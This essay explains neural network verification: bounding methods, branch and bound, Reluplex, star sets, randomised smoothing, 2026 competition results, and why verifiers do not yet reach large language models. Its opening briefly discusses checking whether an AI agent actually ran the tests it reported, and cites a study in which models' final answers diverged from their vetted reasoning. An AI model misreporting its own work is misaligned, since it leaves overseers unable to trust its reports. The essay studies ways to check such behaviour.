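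AI developers publish prose documents about how their models should behave, and one could try to turn these into specifications rule by rule. A rule that the model must reply in the user's language is easy to check, at least approximately. A general rule about honesty is harder to check, though parts of it may be easy. For example, if software logs the actions of a model working as an agent, a program could compare the log with the model's report to settle whether the model ran the tests it said it ran. Wadhwa and colleagues make a similar comparison for two models that write out their reasoning before answering. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was still certified risky in 22 per cent of cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other. Rules that require weighing one consideration against another, such as being helpful without enabling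 harm, have no obvious check of this kind.

### What a partial specification is worth

Sceptics argue that a proof mostly moves risk into the specification rather than removing it. Once a sound verifier has proved a property, the network's outputs can still be wrong only in ways the property allows or on inputs it leaves out. Geng and colleagues concede at the start of their 2024 paper that verification is only as good as the specification. The ACAS Xu work supports this. Its engineers knew their system well and had a lookup table to compare with, but still wrote a property that 35 acceptable networks violated. That mistake was easy to notice because the proof failed. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look again. For example, a network that always advised a strong right turn would satisfy properties 3, 4 and 5.

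The usual reply is that a specification does not have to be complete to be useful. None of the 42 networks can advise "clear of conflict" for any input in the region that property 3 covers, whatever other faults they have. Engineers can also add properties as they notice gaps. Properties 6 and 10 rule out the network that always turns right, because they require "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away.

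I find this reply convincing for ACAS Xu, where a few inequalities describe some of the worst mistakes a network could make. It is weaker for language models. A program can recognise some failures in a short response, such as a leaked address or a known insecure function, and these are worth excluding. But nobody can yet define most of the worst failures, such as deceiving a user or helping with an attack.

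## How do verifiers prove a property?

Most modern verifiers start by searching for a counterexample. If they find none, they calculate bounds on the network's output. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, they divide the problem into smaller cases and bound each one.

A network with two neurons is enough to show how the main methods work. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and computes

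y₁ = x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ − x₂

f = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂).

The largest value of f is 2, which it reaches at (1, 0), among other points. Suppose we do not know this and want to prove that f never exceeds 2.5.

The search for a counterexample usually starts at a random input and repeatedly moves it in the direction that increases f fastest. If the property were f ≤ 1.5, the search would soon find a counterexample, unless it started where both neurons are off and f is flat. No input breaks the limit of 2.5, so here the search finds none. A failed search doesn't prove the property, so the verifier then has to use bounds.

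### Intervals

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, one layer at a time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the rule for a layer y = Wx + b whose inputs lie between l and u:

lower limit of y = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper limit of y = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

Here W⁺ is the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ is the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. For example, y₂ = x₁ − x₂ is largest when x₁ is at its upper limit and x₂ is at its lower limit, which gives 1 − (−1) = 2. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2. ReLU never decreases, so we can apply it to these two limits, and each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2. Adding the two upper limits gives f ≤ 4.

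The bound of 4 is correct but much too loose. The sum y₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and y₂ only at (1, −1), so they cannot both be 2 at once. The possible pairs (y₁, y₂) fill a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Intervals describe only the square around that diamond, which has twice the area, and the bound comes from a corner of the square that no input can reach.

The error grows with depth because each layer starts from bounds that are already too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this on three classifiers of handwritten digits with 256 neurons per layer by replacing a tighter method with intervals in some of the hidden layers. The final bounds did not change noticeably for the two-layer network, but they moved by up to 5.6 for the four-layer network and up to 792 for the six-layer one. Robustness usually depends on much smaller differences between class scores,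 so bounds that are off by hundreds are useless for proving it.

### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids much of this loss by bounding each neuron with a linear formula instead of two numbers. It first needs limits l and u for the neuron's input y. If l ≥ 0, then ReLU(y) is exactly y, and if u ≤ 0, it is exactly 0. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, meaning that it is on for some inputs and may be off for others. CROWN then traps it between two straight lines:

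λy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), for any slope λ from 0 to 1.

Both neurons in the example have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is (y + 2)/2. Substituting it for each ReLU gives

f ≤ (y₁ + 2)/2 + (y₂ + 2)/2 = (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The bound improves from 4 to 3 because of the last substitution. We kept the bound as a formula until it was written in terms of the inputs, so x₂ cancels out. It could not cancel when we replaced y₁ and y₂ with separate ranges. In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output in the same way. At each ReLU, it uses the upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient in the bound.

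A bound of 3 does not prove f ≤ 2.5, so a verifier that used only CROWN would return "unknown". The remaining error comes from the lines. At (1, 0), for example, both neurons output 1, but the upper line allows each to output up to 1.5.

The slope λ of the lower line is free, and α-CROWN chooses it by optimisation. Suppose we wanted to prove that f is never less than x₁. With λ = 0 for both neurons, the lower lines give f − x₁ ≥ −x₁, which can be as low as −1. With λ = 1 they give f − x₁ ≥ x₁, which can also be −1. But with λ = ½ they give

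f − x₁ ≥ (y₁ + y₂)/2 − x₁ = 0,

and the property is proved. α-CROWN finds such slopes by gradient ascent, the kind of procedure that trains networks. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a true bound, so the optimisation can stop at any time without making the result unsound.

However, no choice of slope helps prove f ≤ 2.5, because the upper bound on f uses only the upper lines. A linear program that uses all the lines at once also gives an upper bound of 3. This limit, known as the convex relaxation barrier, applies to any method that relaxes each neuron separately. Shmuel and Katz (2026) discuss it in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*.

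One way past it is to bound several neurons together. Since ReLU(y) = (y + |y|)/2,

f = (y₁ + y₂)/2 + (|y₁| + |y₂|)/2.

Every point in the diamond satisfies |y₁| + |y₂| ≤ 2, so f ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2. This is the exact maximum, and we found it without splitting into cases. But a large network has a huge number of groups of neurons, and finding good joint bounds for all of them takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz therefore compute joint bounds for only a few neurons, which they pick with the rules that verifiers normally use to decide where to split. They added this method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on robustness queries for small digit classifiers. The modified verifier solved 49 per cent more queries than the standard version and took 17 per cent less time.

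### Branch and bound

The more common way to tighten a bound is to split on whether an unstable neuron is on or off. In either case its ReLU becomes linear and needs no approximation. To prove f ≤ 2.5, we can proceed as follows:

1. If y₁ ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0, so f = ReLU(y₂) ≤ 2.
2. If y₁ ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs y₁. The upper line for the second neuron gives f ≤ y₁ + (y₂ + 2)/2, which can still be 3 at (1, 1), so we split again on y₂.
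3. If y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≤ 0, then f = y₁ ≤ 2.
4. If y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0, then f = y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

Cases 1, 3 and 4 cover every input, so the property holds. This method is called branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, discards each one whose bound proves the property, and splits the rest. It stops when the list is empty or when it finds a counterexample. With n unstable neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, but a good bound often proves a case before every neuron has been fixed, as it did here when y₁ ≤ 0.

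A case also comes with a condition, such as y₁ ≤ 0, that can tighten its bound. The proof above never used these conditions, since each formula stays below 2.5 on the whole square. Other properties do need them. Suppose we wanted to show that x₁ is never positive when f is 0. The output is 0 only when y₁ ≤ 0 and y₂ ≤ 0, but on the whole square we know only that x₁ ≤ 1. β-CROWN brings the conditions in by adding a multiple of each to the bound. For any β₁, β₂ ≥ 0,

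x₁ ≤ x₁ − β₁y₁ − β₂y₂,

because the terms we added cannot be negative in this case. With β₁ = β₂ = ½, the right-hand side is x₁ − x₁ = 0, as required. The verifier optimises the β values together with the slopes. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, this avoids having to solve a linear program for every case, and a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases at once.

Verifiers can also split the inputs instead of the neurons. If we cut the square into quarters and apply CROWN to each, the bound is 2.5 on the two quarters where x₁ is positive and lower on the others, which is just enough to prove the property. This works well for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five. But splitting the inputs cannot prove every true property. For example, it cannot prove that f ≤ 2. However small we made the pieces, the bound on the one containing the corner (1, 1) would always be slightly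 above 2, because y₂ changes sign there. Splitting on the neurons proves f ≤ 2 in the three cases above.

Tools compete largely on how well they keep the number of cases down. NeuralSAT, for example, records combinations of neuron states it has found to be impossible, so it can skip every later case that contains one.

### Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

Some exact methods treat verification as a search for values that satisfy a list of constraints. *Reluplex*, by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. It gives each neuron two variables, y for the input to the ReLU and z for the output, and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU constraint z = max(0, y). It then repairs one violation at a time.

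Suppose we ask whether f can be 1.5 or more. One possible run goes like this:

1. Every variable starts at 0. The query needs f ≥ 1.5, so we set f to 1.5. As f = z₁ + z₂, we also set z₁ to 1.5.
2. Now z₁ should equal ReLU(y₁), but y₁ is still 0. We raise y₁ to 1.5.
3. As y₁ = x₁ + x₂, the inputs must add up to 1.5. We choose x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, which makes y₂ = 0.5.
4. Now z₂ should be 0.5. We set it to that, and f rises to 2, which the query allows.

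All the constraints hold, so (1, 0.5) is an answer, and we found it without splitting into cases. If we ask for f ≥ 2.5 instead, the repairs can never succeed. Katz and colleagues let Reluplex repair the same ReLU up to five times before splitting on whether it is on or off. In each resulting case, the constraints are linear and contradict one another (2x₁ ≥ 2.5, for example), which the simplex method detects.

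Reluplex also tightens the limits on the variables, which often shows that a neuron must be on or must be off, so Reluplex doesn't need to split on it. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10 per cent of the neurons was often enough.

Mixed-integer programming writes the choice between on and off as a variable s that must be 0 or 1. For a neuron whose input lies between −2 and 2, the constraints are

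z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ 2s and z ≤ y + 2(1 − s).

If s = 1, the constraints force z = y, and if s = 0, they force z = 0. A general-purpose solver can then look for the largest possible f. It first lets s take any value between 0 and 1, so the last two constraints allow z to be as large as (y + 2)/2. This is the same as CROWN's upper line, so the solver's first bound on f is also 3, and it has to branch on the s variables to lower the bound to 2. α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, combines all the CROWN methods with branch and bound, and switches to mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks.

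### Tracking whole sets

NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, computes the set of all outputs that the inputs can produce. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe its latest version, which represents sets as stars. A star consists of a centre c, some directions v₁, …, vₘ and linear constraints on the coefficients a₁, …, aₘ. It contains every point

c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ

whose coefficients satisfy the constraints. The input square is a star with centre (0, 0), directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coefficients between −1 and 1. To pass it through a linear layer, NNV transforms the centre and the directions and leaves the constraints alone. Here the directions become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the new star is exactly the diamond that intervals could not represent.

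At an unstable ReLU, the exact version of the method cuts the star in two. It keeps the part where y₁ ≥ 0 as it is, and flattens the part where y₁ ≤ 0 so that its first coordinate is 0. Doing the same for y₂ gives four stars, which together show that f takes exactly the values from 0 to 2. The method also tracks which inputs each star came from, so if a property is false, NNV can return the complete set of inputs that violate it, while most verifiers return only one.

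The number of stars can double at every unstable neuron. The approximate version avoids this by keeping a single star and adding a new coefficient for the neuron's output, with CROWN's lines as constraints. For our network, this again gives f ≤ 3. In the 2026 verification competition, the NNV team first searched for counterexamples, then tried increasingly precise approximations, and finally used the exact method where feasible.

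Stars can also represent uncertainty about the weights, such as the rounding error from storing them with fewer digits. Tumlin and colleagues allowed the weights in one layer of a digit classifier to vary by 0.2 per cent of that layer's weight range, which is about the rounding error of 8-bit storage. They proved that 69 of 100 test images would still be classified correctly, while an earlier method proved this for 13. The verifier returned "unknown" for the other 31 because its approximation was too coarse to decide.

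All of these methods are sound. As Singh and colleagues explain, the methods that need less computation are less precise, and designing a verifier largely means managing that trade-off.

| Method | Upper bound on f | When it returns "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | The bound is too loose |
| CROWN and α-CROWN | 3 | The bound is too loose |
| Approximate stars | 3 | The bound is too loose |
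| Joint bounds on both neurons | 2 | The bound is too loose |
| Branch and bound on neurons | 2 | Time or memory runs out |
| Reluplex, mixed-integer programming | 2 | Time or memory runs out |
| Exact stars | 2 | Time or memory runs out |

### Randomised smoothing

The methods above all analyse the network's weights. Randomised smoothing only needs to run the network, so it works on networks of any size, but its guarantee applies to a modified classifier.

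Let F be the original classifier. To classify an input x, the smoothed classifier G adds random noise to every entry of x, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and returns the class that F is most likely to give. Suppose F gives class A to noisy copies of x with probability p, where p is more than a half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that G then returns A for every input whose straight-line (Euclidean) distance from x is less than

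R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The proof bounds how far the probability of class A can fall when someone moves x by a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies moves with x, but the old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the probability can change. In the worst case, all the inputs that F assigns to other classes lie behind a flat boundary in the direction of the move. The probability of A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which is more than a half as long as d is less than R.

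Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so we estimate it by sampling. If F gives class A to all of 10,000 noisy copies, we can say with 99.9 per cent confidence that p is above 0.9993, which makes R about 3.2σ. If only 9,000 of them get class A, R is about 1.2σ. Increasing the sample to 100,000 copies, all given class A, raises R only to 3.8σ.

This is much stronger than ordinary testing. We generate the noise ourselves, so we know the samples come from the right distribution, and the conclusion covers every input within the radius, including any an adversary might choose. But at this confidence level, each certificate has up to a one in a thousand chance of being wrong.

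The guarantee also applies only to G, and F on its own may well misclassify an input within the radius. Getting the protection therefore requires deploying G, which runs F many times for each input and takes a vote. G has to abstain when the vote is too close. F must also be accurate on noisy inputs. A larger σ extends the radius but makes this harder, because the noise obscures details that F relies on.

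A radius measured in Euclidean distance can seem to allow larger changes than it does. An ImageNet photograph, as image classifiers commonly receive it, has 150,528 values, so changing every value by ε moves the image a distance of about 388ε. A radius of 1 therefore allows every value to change by the same amount only up to about 0.0026 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

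NNV has a different probabilistic mode that uses a statistical method called conformal inference. It samples inputs from the region being checked and calculates limits on the network's outputs that hold with a stated probability. This leaves the original network unchanged, but unlike smoothing, it allows some inputs in the region to produce outputs outside those limits.

### From Reluplex to the tools of 2026

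Before 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to verify the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. They first compared it with existing solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit for each. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three almost immediately but timed out on the other five because they required splitting into cases. Of four general-purpose logic solvers, two solved two queries each and the others solved none.

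The real properties took much longer to prove. Property 1 limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Proving it took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total for the 41 networks on which Reluplex succeeded.

The ACAS Xu networks are still a standard benchmark but are no longer difficult. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools in the 2026 competition solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 problems, which appear to test property 1 on all 45 networks. Faster hardware accounts for some of this progress, since the leading tools now run on graphics processors.

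Across the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. To show what simple methods can achieve, one of the organisers entered SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 of the 139 true properties. The comparison is a little unfair to SuperSimple, because it ran without a graphics processor and several benchmarks leave out problems that plain CROWN can solve. Still, the results suggest that splitting and the refinements around it account for most of the proofs on hard problems.

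Vibecheck came second. It solved 3,108 problems, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent.

The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its robustness properties, which range from changes to a single pixel value to small changes to all 150,528. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, it proved only 123 of 200 properties that allow each pixel value to change by at most one brightness level. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which depends more on how many neurons are unstable on the inputs in question and how hard the network's other operations are to bound.

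A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, far more than any other entrant. It is hard to tell whether this is a real advance. The organisers count a reported proof as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's creators had removed nearly all the problems with known counterexamples. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

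Even the best tools make occasional mistakes. The organisers recorded one incorrect answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, counting invalid or missing counterexamples. These methods are mathematically sound, but the programs that implement them can contain bugs and make rounding errors.

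## Why do verifiers not reach large language models?

α,β-CROWN proved every property set for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is slightly smaller, with 124 million parameters, yet the results on it are far weaker. So size alone cannot explain why verifiers struggle with language models.

### Hard problems disguised as networks

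In the paper that introduced Reluplex, Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network violates a property is NP-complete. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the proof translates 3-SAT into a question about a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a list of clauses, such as "a or not b or c", can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. No known algorithm solves it quickly in all cases.

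A network with one hidden layer is enough for the translation. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and each clause becomes a neuron. For "a or not b or c" the neuron is

ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) = ReLU(b − a − c),

which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so y₁ = 1 exactly when every clause holds. Inputs such as ½ would spoil this, so the network also computes

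ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

for each variable x. This is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output, y₂, adds up these terms. The clauses can all hold together exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. The network is about as large as the list of clauses, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT problem fast.

A counterexample to a property is short and easy to check, but some true properties have no short proof of any kind unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which few computer scientists expect. This limit also applies to proofs that people find by understanding the weights.

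These results concern the worst case, so they do not show that any particular network is hard to verify, or that training tends to produce hard ones. Engineers routinely solve logic problems with millions of variables when they check computer chips, because those problems have structure that solvers can exploit. One of the competition's benchmarks consists of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. According to Ladner and colleagues, four tools solved all of them, with a limit of about 100 seconds each.

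Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state, are even harder to verify. Bollig covers the undecidability of their emptiness problem, which means that no algorithm, however slow, can always determine whether such a network accepts at least one input sequence. Siegelmann and Sontag showed why in the 1990s. In exact arithmetic, one number can store an unlimited list of digits. If the state is 0.352, dividing it by 10 and adding 0.7 gives 0.7352, which puts a 7 at the front of the list. With a suitable choice of digits, a few neurons can also read and remove the first one, which is enough to simulate any computer program. A verifier that worked on every recurrent network could therefore tell whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

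In 2024, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved a similar undecidability result for transformers that use exact arithmetic and accept texts of any length. They also showed that the problem becomes decidable when the arithmetic has fixed precision, although it can still take exponential time. Undecidability is not what stops verifiers in practice, because real language models have fixed precision and a maximum input length, so in principle we could settle any property by running every input.

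### Errors that grow with depth

Interval bounds don't account for how neurons depend on one another, and the resulting error multiplies from layer to layer. The layer in the previous section's example, without its ReLUs, turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). Applying it twice gives (2x₁, 2x₂), so inputs between −1 and 1 produce outputs between −2 and 2. The intervals double in width at each application, so they give −4 to 4. After 20 applications, they are 1,024 times as wide as the true range.

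Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the general rule that, over k layers, the width of the intervals can grow in proportion to ρᵏ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Here ρ is 2, while the true range grows by a factor of only √2 per layer.

The measured shift of up to 792 in the bounds for a six-layer digit classifier came from the method of sharing work between two graphics processors, not from a weakness in CROWN. The method split the weight matrices between the processors and used intervals for the neurons inside the split layers, because computing tight bounds there would have required extra communication. Reassembling each matrix just before using it left the bounds unchanged.

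CROWN is exact on linear layers, but its errors at the ReLUs also compound. If a neuron's input lies between −r and r, CROWN's linear upper bound on the ReLU is too high by r/2 at zero. Loose bounds in one layer therefore cause larger errors in the next and make more neurons unstable. Branch and bound can remove these errors, but in the worst case every split doubles the number of cases. GPT-2 has 12 blocks and Llama-3.3-70B has 80, so errors can compound across many layers.

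### Memory

Vorobyov and Ilyushin used CROWN to bound the outputs of a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, for a batch of 2,048 inputs. This took about 27 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor, although the weights occupy only about 4. Splitting both the weights and CROWN's coefficients across two processors halved the memory needed on each to 13.5 gigabytes.

During branch and bound, the verifier stores a separate set of slopes for each case it is working on, and these can take far more memory than the weights. For the six-layer digit classifier, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes, with roughly 4,000 cases in each batch. A small vision transformer with 0.3 megabytes of weights needed about 1 gigabyte. Splitting the weights across processors therefore saves almost nothing. The slopes would have to be split too, which Vorobyov and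 Ilyushin leave for future work. Smaller batches also reduce memory use, with 512 cases at a time needing only 212 megabytes, but the search then takes longer.

The language model GPT-2 represents each token as 768 numbers, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens becomes 768,000 numbers. Suppose all of them can vary, and we want linear bounds on every output of one block. The full matrix of coefficients would have 768,000² entries and take up about 2.4 terabytes.

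The matrix is far too large for one processor to hold, but a verifier can compute it in pieces, and AI companies already train models on many thousands of processors. Memory is therefore the easiest obstacle to remove by spending more money. Spending more helps much less with loose bounds, because the number of cases the verifier must check can grow exponentially.

### Attention and normalisation

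A ReLU is convenient to verify because it can be split into two cases, on and off, and it is exactly linear in each. Transformers contain several operations that no finite number of splits can make linear.

Attention starts by multiplying pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose both numbers equal x, which lies between −1 and 1. Their product x² is never negative, but a verifier that bounds them separately has to allow −1. The model then turns the resulting scores s₁, …, sₙ into weights with the softmax function:

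weight i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)).

Each attention weight depends on every score, and the weights always add up to 1. If two tokens have scores between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both tokens carry the value 10, the weighted sum is always 10. Interval arithmetic bounds each weight separately, without the constraint that they add up to 1, so it gives a range from 2.4 to 17.6.

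Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation. If the verifier can only narrow the standard deviation to between 0.1 and 2, its bounds must cover multiplying the vector by anything from 0.5 to 10. GPT-2's neurons also use a smooth curve instead of ReLU, so they are never exactly linear.

α,β-CROWN handles such functions by cutting a range into smaller and smaller parts, which improves the approximation without ever making it exact. Other tools have further to go. The network types that Tumlin and colleagues list for NNV3 do not include transformers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin had to fix three incompatibilities in α,β-CROWN's underlying library before their version would run on one. Better approximations are an active research topic, and Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*,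 develop a method specifically for self-attention.

### Regions that contain no other text

Nobody can check every possible prompt one at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Even prompts of 16 tokens have 10⁸⁰ possibilities, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

However, a huge number of possible inputs does not prevent verification when similar inputs lie close together. VGG16 takes photographs with 150,528 values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible photographs has more than 362,000 digits. If every value in one photograph can move up or down by one level, the number of resulting photographs has about 71,800 digits, but nearly all of them look the same to a person and a single proof covers them all.

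Text has no comparable neighbourhoods. A verifier can let a prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens, vary slightly, but the embeddings of different tokens usually lie much further apart than the distances for which verifiers can prove anything. The region around a prompt that a verifier can check therefore almost always contains only one text, the prompt itself. A proof about that region shows that the model is stable under small numerical disturbances, which is not what people worry about with language models.

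Larger regions can include real rewordings. In the safeNLP benchmark, the task is to recognise medical questions or questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. The benchmark includes variations of each sentence, made by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. Sentence-BERT, another model, converts every variation into numbers, and the verifier tries to prove a property of the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains them all. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

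This property is more useful than stability in a tiny ball, but a counterexample can be any point in the box, including one that no sentence produces. The proofs also cover only a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons, not Sentence-BERT, the much larger network that supplies its inputs. An attacker's prompt is even harder to enclose in a box because it can be thousands of tokens long and need not resemble any prompt the developers considered.

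### What the competitions show

The annual competition is the best guide to what verifiers can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers seven tools and 25 benchmarks. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won both times. Its overall success rate in 2026 was 94 per cent, but the rate varied widely between benchmarks.

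| 2026 benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
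| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The tools solved 36 traffic sign problems, all by finding counterexamples, and did not prove any property of those networks. The networks' weights and many of their internal values can only be +1 or −1, so the values jump instead of changing gradually.

The time limits are short because the rules of both competitions allow about six hours per benchmark. α,β-CROWN ran on a rented machine whose graphics processor had 24 gigabytes of memory. A company checking an important model could use far more time and hardware, but longer limits do not remove the problem. Ladner and colleagues report that when α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per problem on six image classifiers trained specially to be easy to verify, it ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems, including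 14 per cent of the problems for one network.

### Results on transformers

The vision transformers in the competition have two or three blocks with three attention heads each, and classify small colour photographs. The property to prove is local robustness to changes of at most 1/255 in each pixel value. The creators had removed photographs that a simple method could prove robust, so α,β-CROWN's 123 successes are on the harder cases.

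The creators also simplified the networks by keeping them shallow and narrow and by replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear function after training. The networks classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly. Verifiers still struggle even with these small transformers.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for the whole of GPT-2, with all 12 blocks and its full vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For 20 of 50 prompts, the method certified that the predicted next token stays the same throughout a ball of radius 0.002 around the prompt's embedding.

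These certificates are not strict proofs, because the method approximates the network near the prompt and only estimates the error, which it then multiplies by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5 it certified 54 per cent of the prompts, but some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2.0, 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, BERT-tiny, found no wrong certificates. This is good evidence that 2.0 is large enough, but it is not a proof. Even a strict proof of the same property would reveal little about how GPT-2 responds to other prompts, because the ball around each prompt is so small that it contains almost no other text.

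### Why parameter counts mislead

In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues put the competition's networks at a few hundred to a few million parameters and contrast them with language models that can have hundreds of billions. VGG16 is well above their upper figure for the competition, and some open language models now have a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG16. That ratio does not establish how much more powerful verifiers need to become.

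That ratio is a poor measure of the gap. α,β-CROWN did better on VGG16 than on the vision transformers, although VGG16 has at least 1,800 times as many parameters. Nearly 90 per cent of VGG16's parameters are in its last three layers, which contain only 8,192 of its 13.6 million ReLUs. Those parameters take up memory but add few nonlinear steps. Small changes to a photograph presumably also leave most of the ReLUs stable.

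A transformer, by contrast, reuses its weights for every token. On a prompt of 1,000 tokens, GPT-2 computes about 37 million neuron outputs and 72 million attention weights, and a verifier has to bound every one that can vary. Doubling the length of the prompt doubles the number of neuron outputs and roughly quadruples the number of attention weights, even though the model's parameter count stays the same.

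Difficulty also depends on how the weights express a function. A neuron whose input y always lies between 1 and 3 is stable and simply outputs y. We could replace it with

y = 2 + ReLU(y − 2) − ReLU(2 − y),

which gives the same output but uses two unstable neurons. A competition benchmark called Relusplitter uses this general idea to make networks harder to verify without changing what they compute. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 of its problems, while PyRAT, which came third overall, solved 94.

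The set of inputs matters as much as the size of the model. BEAVER could handle a model with 70 billion parameters because it considered one prompt at a time and only had to run the model. A verifier that could handle an image classifier with a trillion parameters might fail on GPT-2, and its user would still need to find a region of inputs that contains the prompts people care about.

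## Can a network be made easier to prove things about?

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1 and the correct output is x₁. If a network passes x₁ straight through, interval bounds give the exact range, from −1 to 1. Another network might compute a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ and return (a + b)/2. This also equals x₁, but interval bounds give a range from −2 to 2. Ordinary training does not favour either network, because both give the same answers. Engineers who control the training can favour the first, or choose a design for which the required property always holds.

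### Training on the worst case

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly on a training example. For a classifier with two classes, the usual loss is

ln(1 + e^(wrong score − right score)).

Suppose the right class scores 2.5 on some image and the wrong class scores 1.5. The loss is then 0.31. Certified training replaces it with the loss at the worst scores that the bounds allow:

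1. Take all images within ε of the original and compute interval bounds on each score. Say the right score lies between 2 and 3, and the wrong score between 1 and 2.5.
2. Combine the lowest right score with the highest wrong score. With 2 and 2.5, the loss is 0.97.
3. Adjust the weights to lower this loss.

If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for any other class, the bounds prove that the network is robust around that image. Training therefore favours tight bounds as well as correct answers. Early in training, a large ε makes the bounds so wide that the loss gives little guidance for improving the weights, so engineers usually start with ε near zero and raise it gradually.

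Training with tighter bounds, such as CROWN's, gives worse results than training with plain intervals. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter bounds can make the loss jump as the weights change, which makes it harder to minimise.

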